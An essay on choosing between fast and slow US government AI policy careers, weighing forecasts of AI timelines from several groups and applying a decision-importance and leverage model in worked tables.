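The earliest prominent dates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group mainly forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thinks there is an even chance of arrival, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August, when a third member, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

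A simple version of the August method shows where such dates come from. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already lets programmers at the leading companies work twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their normal speed. He assumes that this gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would exist once the speed-up reached 20 times, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, the date would be early 2030.

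The starting point is uncertain too. Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about 4 times in an internal survey, while a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thinks its figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

The group's forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out any slowdown that governments might impose, which some people enter government partly to bring about.

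Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, covers two milestones that each require one AI system to pass a set of tests. The harder set includes assembling a model car. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the easier milestone, "weakly general AI", and November 2030 for the harder one. On 20 June, the forecasts were June 2028 and February 2033. The forecast for the harder milestone moved by more than two years in about four months, so it would be unwise to choose a two-year degree based on one day's forecast.

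The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought about 80 per cent likely, so the medians would be later without that assumption. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

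The last column of this table shows the grade our analyst might hold at each date on her way to running a division in 2037.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Her grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | GS-9 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 or slightly earlier | GS-11 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | November 2030 | GS-13 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | GS-15 or above |

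An automated coder could arrive years before AI dramatically changes civilisation, although Kokotajlo expects the gap to be short. His median forecast for the full automation of AI research and development is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of an interview with him. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

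### Planning for a range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around a single year. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that many equally informed people are wrong. Most individual forecasters are also much less certain than their medians suggest.

Ord's main example is an earlier Kokotajlo forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, but Kokotajlo gave an 80 per cent range from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by presidential term:

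| When it arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo has since shortened his forecast. In August a reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for this milestone less than two and a half years away.

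Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. A book typically takes about five years to have much effect, so on his view the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of its expected value. If the option that looks best before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time once timelines are considered. His list of slow projects includes rising through the ranks of a government.

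By the same reasoning, the odds that a division chief's post in 2037 would come before the milestone are roughly one in four on Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. They are similar on Metaculus's forecast for general AI, which gives a one-in-four chance of it arriving after October 2036. The odds are slightly better than even on Ord's forecast and better still on the expert panel's. On all these forecasts, a slow career is therefore risky but not hopeless.

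These odds still rest on the assumption that a career is worth nothing after transformative AI arrives. They also exclude everything our analyst does before 2037.

### Weighing each period of a career

Trevor Levin, in the newsletter Multiplier, argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, not just when AI will reach some level of capability. He uses two quantities. Decision importance is the share of all consequential decisions about AI expected to fall in a given period. Leverage is how much one person's work changes outcomes in that period, relative to others.

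A career's value is then a sum over periods:

**value = sum of (decision importance × leverage × the person's influence in that period)**

Time in a government post, even a senior one, adds little to a career's total impact unless important decisions are being made and the person can influence them.

#### A master's degree in 2027 and 2028

Levin imagines someone who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or spend the next two years on a public policy master's. He assumes the degree makes her 40 per cent more influential in each year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her résumé matters more.

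If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and work after that doesn't count, getting the degree and skipping it are equally valuable. She would work for seven years without the degree, or for five years with it at 1.4 times the influence, which is equivalent to seven years (5 × 1.4 = 7).

Levin then replaces the deadline with estimates of decision importance from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. According to Levin, Greenblatt forecasts a roughly 50 per cent chance of fully automated AI research and development by March 2031. Yet Greenblatt puts 60 per cent of decision importance after 2032, because people will still have to decide how to use the technology and deal with its risks.

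The last step adds leverage. Levin gives work before 2029 three times the leverage of work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as much as work in that middle period. He argues that few people are working on the problem now, whereas world leaders and many others will probably join if there is more time. He also thinks it is easier to choose useful work when the leading companies, technical methods and politicians are already known.

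| Period | Decision importance | Weight after leverage | Influence without the degree | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 1 | 0 |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 24% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 19% | 1 | 1.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 1 | 1 |

Weighted by decision importance alone, the degree scores slightly higher, at 103 against 100. She loses 15 points by studying before 2029 and gains 18, which is 40 per cent of the 45 points from 2029 to 2036. With the leverage weights, the degree scores only about 73 against 100, because the period she spends studying now counts for 44 per cent.

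The result depends almost entirely on how much more valuable early work is. The degree loses her 15 points before 2029 and gains her 18 from 2029 to 2036, so it is no longer worthwhile once work in the first period has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the second. Leverage after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because her influence by then is the same either way.

Levin used 3, far above that threshold, but he says the leverage figures could be "totally wrong". He adapted them crudely from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. Still, someone who accepts even a weak version of his two reasons will probably arrive at a figure above 1.2.

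A bigger weakness is the assumption that a newcomer has full influence from her first day, but she may spend much of her first year supporting other people's work. If her influence before 2029 is less than 40 per cent of what it will be later, the degree is the better choice even with Levin's threefold leverage. The example fits someone with an offer from a busy AI office much better than someone who would process routine paperwork.

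A shorter degree would also help. If a one-year master's gave the same 40 per cent boost and the importance of decisions were spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, the degree would come out ahead by about 104 to 100 on Levin's weights, because she would be back at work for 2028.

She could also work now and start the two-year degree in 2029. On the same assumptions, this scores about the same as never taking the degree, so working first leaves her choice largely open. She can still enrol if AI has moved slowly by then, but if she takes the degree first, she can't get 2027 and 2028 back. Levin himself is on a four-year leave from a master's and says he probably won't return.

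#### A ten-year climb

The same model can be used to compare two longer careers. The influence figures below are invented for illustration. The first person rises through the civil service and becomes a division chief in 2037. The second becomes a congressional staffer with an AI portfolio early on, then stays at about that level.

| Period | Civil service climb | Congressional staffer |
|---|---|---|
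| Before 2029 | 1 | 2 |
| 2029–32 | 2 | 4 |
| 2033–36 | 3 | 4 |
| After 2036 | 10 | 4 |
| **Total, decision importance only** | **5.25** | **3.70** |
| **Total, with Levin's leverage weights** | **2.79** | **3.12** |

If only decision importance counts, the slow climb comes out ahead, with about three-quarters of its value coming from the senior post. It falls behind on Levin's weights, mainly because they cut the share given to the period after 2036 from 40 per cent to 13 per cent. If decisions after 2036 had the same leverage as those from 2029 to 2036, the slow climb would come out ahead even with triple leverage before 2029. Early leverage is therefore the main concern for someone considering a master's, and late leverage for someone considering a decade in the civil service.

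The climber's total in the table depends on her reaching the senior post. If she had only an even chance of promotion and otherwise stayed at an influence of 3, her total on decision importance would fall to 3.85, barely ahead of the staffer's. On Levin's weights she would be well behind. A person can also combine the routes, for example by working in Congress until 2029 and then moving to an agency at a higher grade.

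### The case for acting now

People who expect AI to automate its own research within about one to four years argue that ordinary career planning no longer works, because it assumes that influence grows slowly over thirty years or more and that early sacrifices are rewarded later. They expect a person to achieve most of what they achieve in a few short, unpredictable periods. They advise doing useful work now near the offices where those periods might occur, and rethinking the plan every few months.

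Their best point is that AI policy has many small subjects in which nobody has much of a head start. In a few months, someone could read almost everything written about how an agency should investigate an escaped AI agent. Supporters of this view say they have seen people go from knowing very little about a narrow subject to being leading experts on it in about a year, which makes a five-year doctorate look hard to justify by comparison.

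This evidence is anecdotal, and a new expert still needs an official who will take her calls. But one year is short enough to be worth trying even for someone who doubts that transformative AI will arrive soon, because she will still have expertise to offer an employer if it doesn't.

Slow legislation also favours starting early. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and that California didn't pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. If a stricter federal law took as long, work on it would have to begin now for it to be in place by late 2029. On the shortest forecasts for transformative AI, even that could be too late, so work on tests and standards that agencies can use under existing law may be a better choice.

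An official's leverage in the next two years also depends on the subject they work on, which a single threefold multiplier doesn't account for. Trump's June 2026 order rules out mandatory licences for new models, so an official who wants licensing may have to wait for another president. Someone who designs the NSA's classified cyber tests has work to do immediately.

### The case for some career capital

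*The US AI policy landscape* takes a middle position. It predicts that the most pivotal policy moments will come when companies first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures. But it argues that some career capital is often still worth building, unless a person is highly confident that AGI will probably arrive by 2027, because the field is small and demand for capable people is growing fast.

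That exception doesn't seem to apply, because the Metaculus median of September 2027 is for the easier milestone. The same forecasters expect general AI in 2030, which leaves time for a fellowship or a year or two as a congressional staffer. According to the guide, people also overestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy more often than they underestimate it. If so, many people who think they need another degree could start now.

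In the model, someone who begins a six-year doctorate in January 2027 and has no influence on policy until 2033 breaks even only if the doctorate makes her about 67 per cent more influential from then on. That figure assumes, in the doctorate's favour, that early work has no extra leverage and that the benefit of the degree never fades. On Levin's weights, the doctorate has to make her more than three times as influential, and few policy jobs reward a doctorate that much.

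General skills also keep their value better than detailed knowledge of today's AI industry. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that in another nine the leading companies, the technology and the politics could all be different. In 2035, a staffer can still use an understanding of how a committee negotiates a bill, but probably not knowledge of which current model fails which test.

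### Whether short timelines give more leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the idea that people should focus on the earliest scenarios. It compares how much good a person could do if AI research and development became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each scenario is.

In the note, the value of working to prevent an AI takeover is how much a person can reduce the risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. If transformative AI arrives early, there would probably be more risk to reduce and fewer people working on it. But a rushed transition might leave a tiny group in control, which would make the future worse even without a takeover. A later arrival gives society more time to prepare, but also makes it more likely that China or another authoritarian government leads.

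In the note's two sets of estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 29 per cent more in one and 54 per cent more in the other if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027. On the higher estimate, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do better to prioritise the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.5 points.

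Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can act immediately may well meet that standard. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. The note doesn't discuss recent graduates separately, but like funders, they need time to turn what they have into useful work. The note tentatively recommends that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, plan for dates around 2045.

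The numbers are very uncertain. The researchers call many of their inputs guesses and say they might have ranked the short scenario first on another day. But the basic argument doesn't need exact figures. A person can have the most influence on a problem in 2027 and still achieve more by working on a different problem that will matter in 2035.

According to the note, governments are also more likely to control the leading AI projects if timelines are long. The note describes this as a loss of influence for AI safety researchers, whose closest ties are with companies. But government control would be an advantage for someone who already has a clearance and ten years in government.

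### If transformative AI is decades away

A person who starts at 25 in 2027 will be 48 in 2050, the expert panel's median year. The average GS-15 employee is now close to that age. If the experts are right, today's recruits will be senior officials when the most important decisions are made, so the usual slow career path fits the timeline well.

This view is plausible. Being good at most tasks in a job is much easier than being reliable at all of them, and the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. According to Ord, the median forecast of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Some early forecasts have also moved later. Lifland's previous model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than the automated coder. He chose 2030 instead to allow for mistakes in the model, and now thinks 2030 looks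 more accurate.

Some evidence points against delay, though. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme. At 75 per cent of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 should therefore still have some plan in case it arrives around 2030.

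Governments could also make the long forecasts come true. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal from the same group, would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, Axios reported. It would do this by slowing research and making AI companies more transparent. If governments adopted something like it, a person who entered in 2027 would be about 13 years into her career when superintelligence arrived, instead of two or three. Governments would also need people to inspect data centres and check that other countries were keeping to the agreement.

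Governments may never adopt such a plan, so this doesn't show that the slow career is the right choice. But people who work on short timelines and people who build long careers partly depend on each other. If the first group wins a delay, the second group gets time to become useful, and the delay will last only if there are enough experienced officials to manage it.

### Who decides after transformative AI

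The 40 per cent probability Greenblatt gives to the period after 2036 is the strongest support for a long government career. Even if AI can do an analyst's work by 2032, governments may still have to decide how to share the gains or whether to let AI systems run parts of an agency. Formal authority could matter more then, which would favour division chiefs over analysts.

But ordinary officials may not make those decisions. An AI takeover would end human government careers. Forethought estimates that if AI research is automated by 2027, there is a 20 to 24 per cent chance that fewer than 20 people will end up controlling almost all the world's resources, even without an AI takeover. In a milder case, a president might rely on a few advisers and their AI systems and ignore the departments.

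In the illustration above, if we count only decision importance, the civil service climb still beats the staffer's career as long as the chance that government posts keep their influence after 2036 is above about 35 per cent. That threshold is fairly low, but it assumes that the climber is certain to be promoted and that late work has as much leverage as early work. If she has only an even chance of promotion, the threshold rises to about 85 per cent.

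### Age, fit and spreading bets

Two people with the same forecast can reasonably make different choices. An experienced lawyer on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee can influence a bill next month, so she should give 2027 and 2028 heavy weight. A first-year student who will graduate in 2030 can't do much about those years, whatever he thinks of Levin's multiplier. He should plan for scenarios in which important decisions remain after he graduates, and he gives up much less than she would by spending years on a degree or other training.

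Fit can matter more than either. Someone who thrives in an agency but would hate the pace of Congress may have twice as much influence at the agency, even though careers there are slower, and that is more than enough to reverse the result in the illustration. People also stay longer in jobs they are good at, and the later rows of any such table count only if they are still in the job.

Small differences between forecasts often don't matter for career choices. When a reader pointed out in August that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not moved closer together, one of the two replied that forecasts of one day and ten days would imply very similar actions. Medians of 2045 and 2050 likewise both leave time for a master's, but medians of 2028 and 2033 may lead to different decisions.

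Unlike one person, a whole field can also prepare for several possible arrival dates of transformative AI at once. If 100 people enter AI policy next year, some can take jobs that matter immediately while others start careers that mature in 2037. So it makes sense for a newcomer to consider which group is short of people, as well as which scenario is most likely.

Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk do too little to prepare for scenarios where transformative AI arrives late, though he admits he can't see all the work being done. Levin isn't sure the field's current balance is far from what his leverage weights imply. Nobody seems to have measured this balance, but the organisations that run policy fellowships could do so fairly easily by asking each applicant in which year they expect to have the most influence.
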